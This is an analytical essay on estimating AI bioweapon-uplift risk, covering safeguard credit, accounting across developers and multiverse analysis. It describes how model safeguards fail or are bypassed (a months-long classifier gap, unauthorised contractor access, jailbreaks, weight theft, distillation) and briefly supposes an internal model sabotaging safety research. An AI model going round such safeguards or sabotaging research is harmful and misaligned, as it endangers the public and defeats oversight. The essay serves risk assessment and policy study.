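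The safety case covers only novices, defined as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, so a developer couldn't apply the resulting credit to everyone in Righetti's model. Biology PhDs account for about an eighth of the uplift in that model. If safeguards prevented 95% of the uplift for the other two groups and none of it for PhDs, 17% of the total uplift would remain instead of 5%.

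### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

An analyst could instead ask experts how much safeguards would reduce the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, and at 0.4% if protective measures were also in place. The baseline was 0.3%, so the measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 added percentage points, a credit of about 89%.

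But that figure is for a bundle of measures. The experts assumed that:

- frontier models had to be proprietary, so that nobody could download them
- AI companies had safeguards against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse
- major economies legally required companies that make synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their customers and orders

A single developer controls only its own models and safeguards. If developers' measures accounted for half of the reduction, the credit would be about 45%. That would leave a yearly risk of 0.65% in Righetti's model, compared with 0.24% if the developer claimed credit for the whole bundle.

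Screening also hinders attackers who don't use AI, so part of the reduction may come from a lower baseline. If screening alone cut the baseline to 0.2%, the final 0.4% would include 0.2 percentage points of uplift instead of 0.1. In the safety case, Clymer and colleagues treat society's defences as changes to the chance of success or to the damage. An analyst following them would include screening in those estimates and leave it out of the credit for safeguards, which avoids counting it twice.

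SaferAI gives no credit for safeguards in its cyberattack models. Murray and colleagues argue that developers who track only capabilities can't know how much their protections reduce risk, because they never measure the risk itself. An estimate that leaves out safeguards gives them a baseline for measuring that reduction. It also suits an AI model that anyone can download, since users can run it without the developer's filters. For a well-protected model, however, zero credit is almost certainly too low. Crediting safeguards with an 89% reduction would lower Righetti's estimate from 12,000 additional deaths a year to about 1,300, a larger difference than most of the disagreements between his reviewers.

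### Eleven months without classifiers

Red-team tests measure how well safeguards work where they are running, so they could not have revealed a gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. The Next Web reports that the filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for all traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated 133 million unfiltered exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic found that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers in its threat model.

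The cause was a setting, intended for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged requests. An analyst who treated blocking and later review as independent layers would have been wrong for all eleven months.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

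That conclusion is plausible, but the absence of misuse is weak evidence about how dangerous such a gap is. Even at Righetti's rate for biology PhDs, 0.3 attempts per million people per year, a random group of 50,000 would make about one attempt every 67 years. Finding none in eleven months is therefore unsurprising, whether or not the unprotected models could have helped an attacker. However, the contractors might not have been a random group, because Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

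The gap would barely change the credit if the credit were based on the share of users affected. The gap matters much more if attackers look for unprotected channels. If safeguards are 95% effective outside the gap, 7% of the uplift remains when 2% of it goes through the gap, and 24% remains when 20% does. No test of the classifiers could show which of these shares is closer to the truth.

In April 2026 Anthropic also learned that a few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which had no blocking classifiers for biology during about two of the weeks when this access was possible. Anthropic also exempts some users after checking their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. Such exemptions can be sensible, but they put coverage below 100% even when everything works as intended.

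Anthropic's February *Risk Report* listed the classifiers, the manual vetting of exempt users and protection against theft among its safeguards, but did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company now says that discovering this gap makes other unknown gaps more likely. An analyst could include this in the estimate. A 10% chance of an undiscovered gap that makes the safeguards useless would reduce a credit of 95% to 85.5%.

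### Decay, theft and switching

Safeguards can become less effective after release, when many more people are looking for weaknesses. If safeguards normally stop 95% of the uplift but fail completely for one month a year, about 13% of the uplift remains on average, instead of 5%.

This average may be too pessimistic for attacks that require months of help. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden discovery that defeats all of a model's safeguards. With their example figures, risk took three months to exceed the threshold because attackers needed time to use their new access. They therefore consider one month long enough for the developer to respond, though they call that period arbitrary and acknowledge that a month would be too long for attacks that take only days.

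However, the month begins when the developer identifies the problem. Anthropic cut off the contractors' unauthorised access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. The classifier gap had lasted eleven months. An estimate should include the time it takes to notice a failure, which is harder to predict than the time it takes to fix one.

If someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, they can run it without the developer's classifiers or account checks. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that stolen weights reach the relevant attackers, and that safeguards otherwise stop 95% of the uplift. The expected share of uplift remaining is then about 8% in the first year and 13% by the third, because the developer can't undo a theft. Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for still treating theft by nation states as beyond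 the scope of its protections. Theft by a state matters to an estimate of the risk from lone attackers mainly if the state passes the model on or loses control of it.

Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. Mowshowitz notes that the copy may have the same dangerous capabilities without the safeguards.

Attackers may also switch to another company's model. If half of those stopped by the safeguards get equivalent help elsewhere, a 95% credit removes only 47.5% of the total uplift, regardless of which developer the analyst attributes the rest to. Switching was less of a concern for the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, because the protected scenario assumed restrictions on all frontier models. This gives a single developer another reason not to apply their 89% figure to its own safeguards.

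### Evidence for a given credit

A credit can't exceed either coverage or effectiveness, so a developer needs strong evidence for both. The next table assumes that the two are equal. The last column shows how many independent tests the safeguards would have to pass without a single failure to demonstrate the required effectiveness with 95% confidence:

| Credit claimed | Coverage and effectiveness each needed | Tests without a failure |
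|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 9 |
| 90% | 95% | 57 |
| 99% | 99.5% | about 600 |
| 99.9% | 99.95% | about 6,000 |

Independent attempts are hard to obtain. Six hundred attempts by one person using variations of the same approach may provide little more evidence than a few. Clymer and colleagues recommend a varied red team that is more skilled than the expected attackers, has at least the same resources and earns bonuses for success. Its members should own no shares in the developer. The team should also test all the layers together, so that the result reflects any tendency they have to fail on the same requests.

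For coverage, the developer needs a list of every route to the model, including those for staff, contractors and exempt users. It could regularly test each route with harmless requests that the classifiers are set to block. Testing the contractor platforms this way would probably have exposed Anthropic's gap in the first week. The developer could then estimate how much of the risk goes through each route, assuming that some attackers will look for the weakest one.

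Records of misuse that a company has stopped are much weaker evidence of how well its safeguards work, because they don't show how much misuse it missed. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, but ten detected cases could be ten out of eleven or ten out of a thousand. A developer could estimate the share it misses by having outsiders imitate attackers without telling the monitoring team, then counting how many the team catches.

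Because safeguards change, the credit should also have an expiry date. A developer that repeats its tests every month could justify using last month's result if it also allows for failures between tests. A developer that tested only before release would have to estimate how much its safeguards have weakened since then. Until it has data on that, a lower credit is easier to defend.

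## Dividing risk among models, developers and years

After subtracting the credit for safeguards, an analyst can compare the remaining risk with a limit only if the two have the same unit. A limit of 1% might apply to a model, a developer or the whole industry, and to a quarter, a year or a decade. Suppose four developers each offer five models, and each model has a separate 0.1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe:

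| Unit | Probability of a catastrophe | Within a limit of 1%? |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one year | 0.1% | Yes |
| One developer, one year | 0.5% | Yes |
| Whole industry, one quarter | 0.5% | Yes |
| Whole industry, one year | 2.0% | No |
| One developer, ten years | 4.9% | No |
| Whole industry, ten years | 18% | No |

The choice of time period can determine whether a risk estimate exceeds a limit. A risk of 1% a year comes to 9.6% over ten years ($1 - 0.99^{10}$). Anthropic's high-end figure for novel biological and chemical weapons is 1 in 50 per decade, which Mowshowitz restates as 0.2% a year. This exceeds a limit of 1% per decade but not one of 1% per year. Converting between annual and ten-year figures in this way assumes that the annual risk stays constant. If it started at 0.2% and grew by half every year as models improved, the ten-year risk would be about 21% instead of 2%.

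### Splitting a risk until each part passes

If a risk limit applies to each model separately, a developer can meet it by splitting one model into two. Suppose the limit is 0.5% a year and a model poses a risk of 0.8%, half from hacking and half from biology. The developer could sell programmers a version that refuses biology questions and sell biologists a version that refuses to hack. Each version would meet the limit with a risk of 0.4%, but the total would still be 0.8%.

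A limit per reporting period has a similar weakness. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If a regulator allowed 1% per report, a developer with a yearly risk of 3% would exceed the limit with half-yearly reports (1.5% each) but meet it with quarterly ones (0.76%).

Small releases can each fall below a reporting threshold as well as a risk limit, much as they can when the baseline moves with each AI generation. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for regulation would require a system card when a model is materially more capable than any the developer has already deployed, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable one. A developer that improved its models in small enough steps might never have to write a system card, though it would still owe a risk report every six months. Anthropic's own policy is stricter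 because it compares a new model with those whose risks the company has publicly analysed, so small improvements add up until they trigger an analysis.

A yearly risk limit also treats models that developers can withdraw the same as models they can't. At 0.1% a year, a model retired after two years adds a total risk of 0.2%. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, adds about 2% if people use it for twenty years.

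Some thresholds can be met by either a model or its developer. A model can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research by being able to replace all the company's research staff, or the company can meet it if AI doubles its overall pace of progress. Zinner explains that this is how Anthropic could meet the threshold in November although its newest model did not. Anthropic measures progress in multiples of effective computing power, so doubling the pace means squaring the yearly multiple. If the normal pace is ninefold a year, double the pace is 81-fold, not 18-fold.

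### Four developers with equal models

The analyst could add up the risks of the twenty models in the table because those risks were separate. Misuse risks often overlap, because an attacker needs only one good model. Suppose four developers offer equally capable models that together add 0.90 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic, the increase in Righetti's estimate. If one developer withdrew its model, attackers would use another and the risk would stay the same, so each developer's marginal risk is zero. But any one of the models alone would add all 0.90 points, so each developer's absolute risk is 0.90 points.

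Under the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, each participant's share is the average amount it adds to the total across all the orders in which the participants could join. The shares always sum to the total. Here, whichever of the four developers comes first adds all 0.90 points and the other three add nothing. Each comes first in a quarter of the orders, so its share is 0.225 points.

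| Method | Each developer | Sum for all four |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute risk | 0.90 | 3.60 |
| Shapley value | 0.225 | 0.90 |

Only the Shapley shares add up to the total risk, and they also change when a developer adds safeguards. If one developer cut its absolute risk by 95%, to 0.045 points, its share would fall to about 0.011 and the others' shares would rise to about 0.296. The total would stay at 0.90, because attackers would switch to the other three. The smaller share is a useful incentive, though it seems odd to credit a developer for safeguards that have not yet made anyone safer. If all four developers added the same safeguards, the total would fall to 0.045.

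The result of this method depends on which developers the analyst counts. With a limit of 0.20 points per developer, the four developers all fail at 0.225 each. If the analyst decides that a fifth company has an equally capable model, each share drops to 0.18 and all five pass, although the total risk is unchanged.

In practice, overlap is rarely complete. Suppose attackers divide evenly among the four models, and a fifth of those who lost access to one would give up instead of switching. Each developer's marginal risk would then be 0.045 points, a twentieth of its absolute risk. This estimate depends on a guess about how persistent attackers are.

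### Which figure suits which decision

A developer deciding alone whether to withdraw a model has good reason to use marginal risk, since that is all its decision can remove. If it withdraws the model and the risk stays at 0.90 points, the world loses any benefits the model provided and is no safer. Anthropic adds that a careful developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

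Absolute accounting prevents all developers from reporting zero risk at once. If all four use marginal risk, a regulator receives four truthful reports of zero while AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, on Righetti's median estimate. Timing makes this worse because the first developer to release a model adds all 0.90 points, but a second that releases an equal model a week later adds nothing. From then on, the first can also claim a marginal risk of zero.

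The two methods suit different decisions, so they conflict less than they appear to. If one developer withdraws, the risk does not fall, whereas a rule that binds all four can remove all 0.90 points. A regulator estimating the effect of its own decision therefore arrives at the full figure. Anthropic's June proposal would have the government hold all equally capable models to the same standards, which would leave a developer little room to argue that its rivals would create the risk anyway.

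### How developers' policies treat rivals

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk was the risk its systems posed "over and above the risks posed by other AI developers' systems". Absolute risk was the level of risk the industry would impose "if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours". For both known and novel weapons, the choice of measure did not change Anthropic's grade.

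Anthropic's "absolute" risk measures how dangerous the industry would be if every developer behaved like Anthropic, which is not quite the same as the risk that runs through one developer. If a developer's safeguards stop 95% of the uplift while its three equally capable rivals have no safeguards, its absolute risk on this definition is 0.045 points and its marginal risk is zero. Both figures are correct, but the actual risk is 0.90 points. The definition is a fair test of a company's conduct, but a reader could easily mistake it for an estimate of the danger. Version 3.4 of the policy uses the term differently, to mean "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations".

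The policy allows Anthropic to rely on marginal risk, with conditions. If it judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and partly justifies going ahead by its small marginal contribution, it must publish:

- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it sees in continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation

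If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited.

These are useful checks on disclosure, but they don't limit the risk. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A single company can't avoid the risks its rivals pose, but if every company treats the others' risks as unavoidable, no company has to avoid any of them. Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system depends on the safeguards its developer chooses, which counts against treating rivals' risks as fixed.

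An appendix to the policy says that Anthropic would delay developing models that cross its automated-research threshold if it had a clear lead and could not yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or if all its relevant competitors could make such an argument and it could not. The second commitment lapses if even one relevant competitor cannot make that argument. Under the policy, Anthropic would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has since paused the general release of new advanced models, on 30 November, so that safety measures could keep up.

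Comparisons with rivals predate Anthropic's current policy. According to Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account by an Anthropic employee, the company reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, even while it promised to keep absolute risk at an acceptable level.

Other companies have comparable clauses. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's, though they could fall almost to the same level. The condition about overall risk considers only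 the marginal risk from OpenAI's change, so it is easiest to meet when a dangerous rival already exists.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month reserves its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If two companies release equally capable models, arguably neither model meets that condition.

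GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, GovAI would rather companies be honest about their constraints than make promises they won't keep.

### Open-weight models as the comparison

A developer can also argue that an open-weight model will soon offer attackers the same help without any filters. In August 2026, for example, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that came close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at coding and agent tasks, according to 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*. The longer the closed model stays ahead, the weaker this argument is.

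Suppose a closed model adds 0.90 percentage points of risk per year until an equally capable open-weight model appears. With a three-month lead, its developer is responsible for about 0.23 points, and with a six-month lead, 0.45. Open-weight models may catch up sooner in some skills than in others, so the choice of benchmark for measuring the lead could easily double the estimated marginal risk. Coding tests don't measure help with biological weapons, so a developer that applied the lead measured on them to Righetti's scenario would be guessing that the lead is the same for biological weapons.

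A company that releases a better model every three months keeps renewing its lead, so its marginal risk never reaches zero, even if open-weight models eventually match each model it releases.

The figures above assume that the open-weight model would have arrived on the same day without the closed one, but the closed model may have sped it up. Competitors distil leading models, and Mowshowitz lists other ways in which Anthropic speeds up its rivals, such as the spread of its research and the investment that its success attracts. If the open-weight model would otherwise have arrived a year later, the closed model's developer is also responsible for the risk from that extra year, which the figures omit.

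Publishers of open-weight models can make the same argument, but mainly by pointing to other open-weight models. If the closed models all have safeguards that stop 95% of the uplift, the first equally capable open-weight model has a marginal risk of 0.855 points. Once a second such model exists, each has a marginal risk of zero.

### Risks that need several models

Two models can be dangerous mainly in combination. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that general-purpose AI and specialised biological software may create greater risks together than either does alone. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent alone might add 0.05 percentage points of risk, a biological tool alone might also add 0.05, and the two together might add 0.50.

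Testing each model alone would find a risk of 0.05 points, so the two tests would account for only 0.10 of the 0.50 points. Removing either model would eliminate 0.45, so the two marginal risks sum to 0.90, almost twice the total. The Shapley value assigns 0.25 to each. Marginal accounting assigned no risk to any of the four interchangeable models, but here it gives the highest figure of the three methods. A developer could get a low figure by testing its model in isolation.

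### Use before release

A limit on released models leaves out models a company uses only internally. Axios reported in August that Anthropic has no plans to release its "Model 2". Model 2 solved 62.8% of a set of Anthropic's past research problems, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. People outside the company can't ask it for help with a weapon, but someone could steal it, an insider could misuse it, or it could sabotage the company's research.

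A developer has little reason to discount the risk that its model sabotages its safety research just because rivals have similar models, since a competitor's model would not have done the same damage there. If four developers each create a 0.2% yearly risk of such sabotage, the combined risk is about 0.8% a year, and each developer's marginal risk is its own 0.2%.

Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than earlier ones, and the company allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that it is using such a model. Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's decision to review models before using them internally, but notes that this review is much shorter than the one before release and mostly consists of discussions among key staff. The evidence also comes largely from earlier versions of the model. An estimate that counts risk only from release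 day would miss the period when the company knows least about the model.

### A budget for the whole industry

Industries with several hazards at one site have rules for adding them together. The EU's Seveso III directive (2012) on industrial accidents sets threshold quantities for dangerous substances. If a site holds 60% of the threshold for each of two toxic substances, the operator adds the fractions, and the site counts as over the threshold at 120%. An AI regulator could do the same with a developer that has used 60% of its limit for biology and 60% for hacking.

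Rules on radioactive discharges in England and Wales limit radiation doses at several levels at once. The maximum planned dose to a member of the public is 0.3 millisieverts a year from a new source and 0.5 from a whole site, within a general limit of 1 millisievert. Three new sources on one site could each meet the source limit at 0.2 millisieverts, but together they would exceed the site limit at 0.6. Separate limits for each model, each developer and the whole industry would similarly remove most of the benefit to a developer of splitting a model in two.

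Adding up the risks from individual models can miss causes that affect several models at once. US regulators use a benchmark of one severe core accident per 10,000 reactor-years, which for six independent reactors means about six per 10,000 years at the site. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami led to meltdowns in three of the plant's six reactors. The AI equivalent would be a fault that disables the filters on all of a company's models at once.

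Suppose a regulator allows the AI industry to add 0.40 percentage points of risk a year and gives four developers 0.10 each. If their models are interchangeable, the total risk could be as low as 0.10, and the budget would be stricter than necessary. If the models are more dangerous in combination, the total risk could exceed 0.40 even if every developer complies. If a fifth developer entered, the regulator would have to either cut each allowance to 0.08 or raise the industry limit to 0.50.

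Developers could trade allowances, as factories trade permits to emit carbon dioxide. But a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever factory emits it, while the risk a model adds depends on what other models can already do. A model that duplicates four others adds almost nothing, and one with a new dangerous ability adds its full risk. The regulator would also have to deduct the risk from open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because nobody can withdraw them. If that risk took up 0.15 of the 0.40 points, the four developers would have about 0.06 each.

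## Computing the estimate under every defensible combination of choices

An analyst who can't settle a choice can compute the estimate each way. With several unsettled choices, the analyst can compute every combination and publish all the results. Researchers call this a multiverse analysis. It began in psychology as a way to check how much a finding depends on decisions about processing the data.

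### Multiverses and specification curves

*Increasing Transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced the method by applying it to a published study of 275 women. The study had found that fertility was associated with lower religiosity in single women and higher religiosity in women with partners (p = 0.012). Its researchers had to decide which days of the cycle counted as fertile, how to determine the timing of each woman's cycle, whether a woman who was dating one man counted as single, and which women to exclude.

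Steegen et al. listed the reasonable options for each decision, taking them where possible from the original researchers' other papers. Of the 180 possible combinations, they dropped 60 as inconsistent, such as those that excluded women by one measure of cycle length and then dated their cycles by another. They ran the original test on the other 120, and only seven gave a significant result.

In a follow-up study of 502 women, 88 of 210 combinations of choices gave a significant result, and the result depended a lot on how the analyst classified women who were dating one man. A clearer question about relationships would have removed that choice and left 70 combinations. Steegen et al. call this "deflating the multiverse". By contrast, registering a plan in advance commits the researcher to one combination and leaves the other 209 unexamined.

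Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, the three psychologists who wrote about "researcher degrees of freedom" in 2011, later developed a way to display such results. *Specification Curve* (2015) sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and plots them as a line of dots. Marks below each dot show which options produced it, so a reader can see which choices go with high or low results. The plot includes only specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't nearly duplicate one another.

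One of their examples is a paper claiming that hurricanes with female names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable specifications, with estimates from one death fewer to 12 more, and only 37 gave a significant result supporting the claim. They then test whether the whole curve could have arisen by chance. A computer shuffles the names among the hurricanes, which removes any real link with deaths, and recomputes all 1,728 estimates. Repeating this many times shows what curves look like when names have no effect.

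### What changes with expert judgement

A risk estimate built on expert judgement has no data set to shuffle, so there is no equivalent of that last test. The analyst can only compare the results with one another and with a limit.

Results for a risk estimate are also harder to produce. All 120 religiosity results came from the same women's answers, and a computer could recalculate them in moments, but a new specification in a risk estimate may need new answers from experts. If the analyst changes the baseline from no AI to last year's model, the experts have to consider a different question. An analyst who can't ask them that question can approximate the change with a multiplier, but this assumes that each choice has the same proportional effect whatever the other choices are.

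Righetti's survey shows how wrong that assumption can be. In his own estimates, including AI's help in finding more dangerous viruses roughly quadruples the added deaths. The medians from his six specialists imply that it raises them from 2,000 to 63,000, a factor of about 32. The effect of including virus discovery therefore depends heavily on whose figures the analyst uses.

A multiverse also differs from varying the parameters within one model. Righetti's simulation varies the parameter values, and his online calculator lets readers enter their own. But every draw uses the same scope and baseline, includes no safeguards, and comes from one person's ranges. Murray and colleagues sample the answers of several estimators, but they also keep the structure fixed for each attack.

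The draws in a simulation also have probabilities, whereas specifications do not. About 5% of Righetti's draws with AI are below 1,200 deaths a year, so on his assumptions there is about a 5% chance that the true figure is that low. An analyst can combine the two methods by running a full simulation for each specification. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) provides a formal basis for this by treating each specification as a probability distribution instead of a single number.

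As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a multiverse analysis of an AI risk estimate. Carpenter and colleagues propose generating many scenarios, but they don't vary the baseline, the accounting and the other choices in combination. A study cited in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* comes closer, because it estimated excess deaths under alternative baselines.

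### Ninety-six versions of one estimate

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 1,000 added deaths a year, and a developer starts from Righetti's estimate of 12,000. The next table lists six choices from earlier sections, with a multiplier for each option. The starting option's multiplier is always 1.

| Choice | Starting option | Alternative | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathways | Known viruses | AI also helps find viruses | 4 | Righetti's two scenarios |
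| Baseline | No AI | Previous generation of AI | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Safeguards | No credit | 70% or 95% credit | 0.3 or 0.05 | Assumed |
| Accounting | Whole risk | Equal shares for four developers | 0.25 | Assumed |
| Panel | Righetti | His eleven reviewers | 0.5 | His survey |
| Summary | Median | Mean | 4 | Lognormal fit to his range |

One choice has three options and the other five have two each, which makes 96 specifications. The results range from about 38 deaths a year (12,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.5) to 192,000 (12,000 × 4 × 4), a factor of 5,120.

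| Safeguard credit | Lowest | Median | Highest | Under 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 12,000 | 192,000 | 1 of 32 |
| 70% | 225 | 3,600 | 57,600 | 7 of 32 |
| 95% | 38 | 600 | 9,600 | 19 of 32 |
| All specifications | 38 | 3,000 | 192,000 | 27 of 96 |

Seventy of the results are below 12,000 and only 20 are above it, because four of the six choices happen to have only lower alternatives. With a different starting point, some of those choices would have had higher alternatives instead, so the imbalance doesn't suggest that 12,000 is too high.

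### How many choices it takes to pass

The developer has to cut the estimate of 12,000 by a factor of 12 to reach the limit. There are four ways to get under it without making any unnecessary change:

| Changes from the starting options | Number of changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% safeguard credit | 1 | 600 |
| 70% credit, shared accounting | 2 | 900 |
| 70% credit, newer baseline, reviewers' figures | 3 | 900 |
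| Shared accounting, newer baseline, reviewers' figures | 3 | 750 |

The developer could disclose every one of these changes and describe it accurately. The last route doesn't even require safeguards.

A regulator can make passing harder by settling some choices in advance. If it requires the mean, the estimate starts at 48,000, and the developer needs at least two changes to pass, such as a 95% credit and shared accounting. If it also requires the developer to include virus discovery, the estimate starts at 192,000. The developer then passes only with all four of the 95% credit, shared accounting, the newer baseline and the reviewers' figures, which together reduce the estimate to 600.

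The number of changes doesn't measure how hard they are to justify. A 95% credit is a single change, but it requires coverage and effectiveness of about 97.5% each if the two are equal. Demonstrating that effectiveness with 95% confidence takes about 117 independent tests without a failure. Using the reviewers' median requires no new evidence, since Righetti has already published it.

### Finding the most influential choice

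The simplest way to find which choice matters most is to change one at a time and hold the others fixed. The choice about safeguards can change any result by a factor of 20. The choices about pathways, accounting and the summary statistic can each change it by a factor of four, and those about the baseline and the panel can each change it by a factor of two.

For a numeric limit, it is also useful to count how many specifications pass under each option:

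| Choice | Passing with the starting option | Passing with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 1 of 32 | 7 of 32 (70% credit), 19 of 32 (95%) |
| Accounting | 7 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Pathways | 20 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Summary | 20 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Baseline | 10 of 48 | 17 of 48 |
| Panel | 10 of 48 | 17 of 48 |

These counts don't show that one choice can determine how much another matters. Dividing the risk among four developers raises the number of combinations that pass from 0 to 1 out of 16 without safeguard credit, but from 6 to 13 with a 95% credit.

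Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, handle this with a decision tree. A computer tries every way of dividing the results in two according to a single choice and keeps the division that leaves the least variation within the two groups. It repeats this within each group, then removes the branches that explain little. In a smaller version of the hurricane example, with 144 specifications, the pruned tree still explained 91% of the variation.

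The procedure uses the logarithms of the 96 results so that the few largest do not dominate. It first separates the specifications with a 95% credit from all the others, and this split explains about 40% of the variation.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) uses a simpler display for economic and social research of this kind. A grid under each specification curve marks the options for the three choices that most often overturned the published finding.

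Any such ranking depends on how far apart the analyst sets the options. Safeguards come first here because their options span a factor of 20. If the strongest credit had been 75%, safeguards would have had the same maximum effect as accounting. The ranking is still a reasonable guide to what to study next. If tests established that the right credit was 70%, that would remove 64 of the 96 specifications and lower the highest result to 57,600. Settling the choice of panel would remove 48 specifications but could at most halve the highest result.

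### The share under the limit is not a probability of safety

Since 27 of the 96 results are under the limit, a developer might report that its model is acceptable in 28% of reasonable analyses, and a critic might reply that it is unacceptable in 72%. It would be a mistake to read either figure as a probability. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman call this mistake the "illusion of probability", the assumption that a result which turns up more often is more likely to be correct.

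The share of specifications that give a result depends on which options the analyst happened to list. If the developer adds safeguard credits of 92% and 94% to the three already there, the share of specifications under the limit rises from 28% to 41%. If a critic instead adds 20% and 40%, it falls to 19%. Neither change reflects new evidence about the safeguards. The lowest and highest results stay the same in both cases, as does the smallest number of changes needed to pass, so these are better figures to report than the share.

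Weighting the options helps only partly. An analyst who puts a 10% chance on the 95% credit being right, 40% on the 70% credit and 50% on no credit would get a weighted share of 16%. One who puts the chances at 80%, 15% and 5% would get 51%. Both still weight the options for the other five choices equally. Some of those choices aren't questions of fact, so they can't have probabilities in the ordinary sense. For example, the regulator has to decide whether the limit applies to the median or the mean, because no experiment could reveal the answer.

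Condensing the 96 results into one number doesn't avoid the problem. Their average is about 11,900 and their median is 3,000, so the developer would exceed a limit of 5,000 if judged by the average but not if judged by the median. Steegen et al. stress that a multiverse analysis has no threshold for declaring a finding robust, although they suggest that averaging may be a fair first step when the options are equally plausible.

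Rohrer and colleagues also describe a stricter reading, which counts every result from a justified specification as possible, however rarely it occurs. On that reading, a developer shows that it is under the limit only if every justified specification gives an estimate under the limit. Adding favourable options to the list therefore doesn't help the developer, but a single badly chosen option can decide the outcome. Even a developer that passed on every specification would have shown only that its model adds fewer than 1,000 expected deaths a year, which many people would not call safe.

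### When some options are better than others

A multiverse analysis can mislead if its options aren't equally good. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) gives the example of an analysis with five choices, each between two options, one of which is clearly better. Only one of the 32 specifications, or 3%, uses the better option every time. With three options per choice, the figure is 0.4%. The large number of specifications nonetheless makes the analysis look thorough.

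They demonstrated this with simulated data on inflammation and depression, with the true effect set at 0.20. A mechanical multiverse of 1,216 specifications gave a median effect of 0.01, from which a reader would have concluded that there was no effect. They then removed the options they could show were inferior. This left open whether fatigue was a cause or a consequence of depression, so they ran a separate multiverse of six specifications under each assumption. All six estimates were between 0.14 and 0.16 under the correct assumption and close to zero under the wrong one.

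The same dispute has arisen over real data. Linde and colleagues describe a multiverse of 3.6 billion specifications that seemed to show that findings in political science are fragile. A critic replied that many of the specifications violated basic statistical assumptions. When she removed most of the unjustified ones, the results became more stable.

Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend sorting the choices before computing anything. If the options are equivalent, they belong in the same multiverse analysis. If one option is better, the analyst should use it and drop the rest. If nobody knows which is better, the analyst should explore the options separately. They also warn against mixing specifications that answer different questions.

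Sorting the choices this way changes the bioterrorism example a great deal. The baseline, the accounting and the summary statistic determine what question the estimate answers, so the wording of the limit should settle them. Suppose the regulator specifies the mean number of deaths that AI adds, compared with a world without AI, and doesn't let developers divide the total. Only pathways, safeguards and the panel remain open, which leaves 12 specifications:

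| Safeguard credit | Known viruses, Righetti | Known viruses, reviewers | With virus discovery, Righetti | With virus discovery, reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48,000 | 24,000 | 192,000 | 96,000 |
| 70% | 14,400 | 7,200 | 57,600 | 28,800 |
| 95% | 2,400 | 1,200 | 9,600 | 4,800 |

None of the 12 combinations gives an estimate under the limit of 1,000, so all 27 passes in the full multiverse depended on at least one of three choices: the median, the newer baseline or shared accounting. If the regulator instead applied the limit to each developer's quarter share, 2 of the 12 would pass. Both use a 95% credit and include only known viruses.

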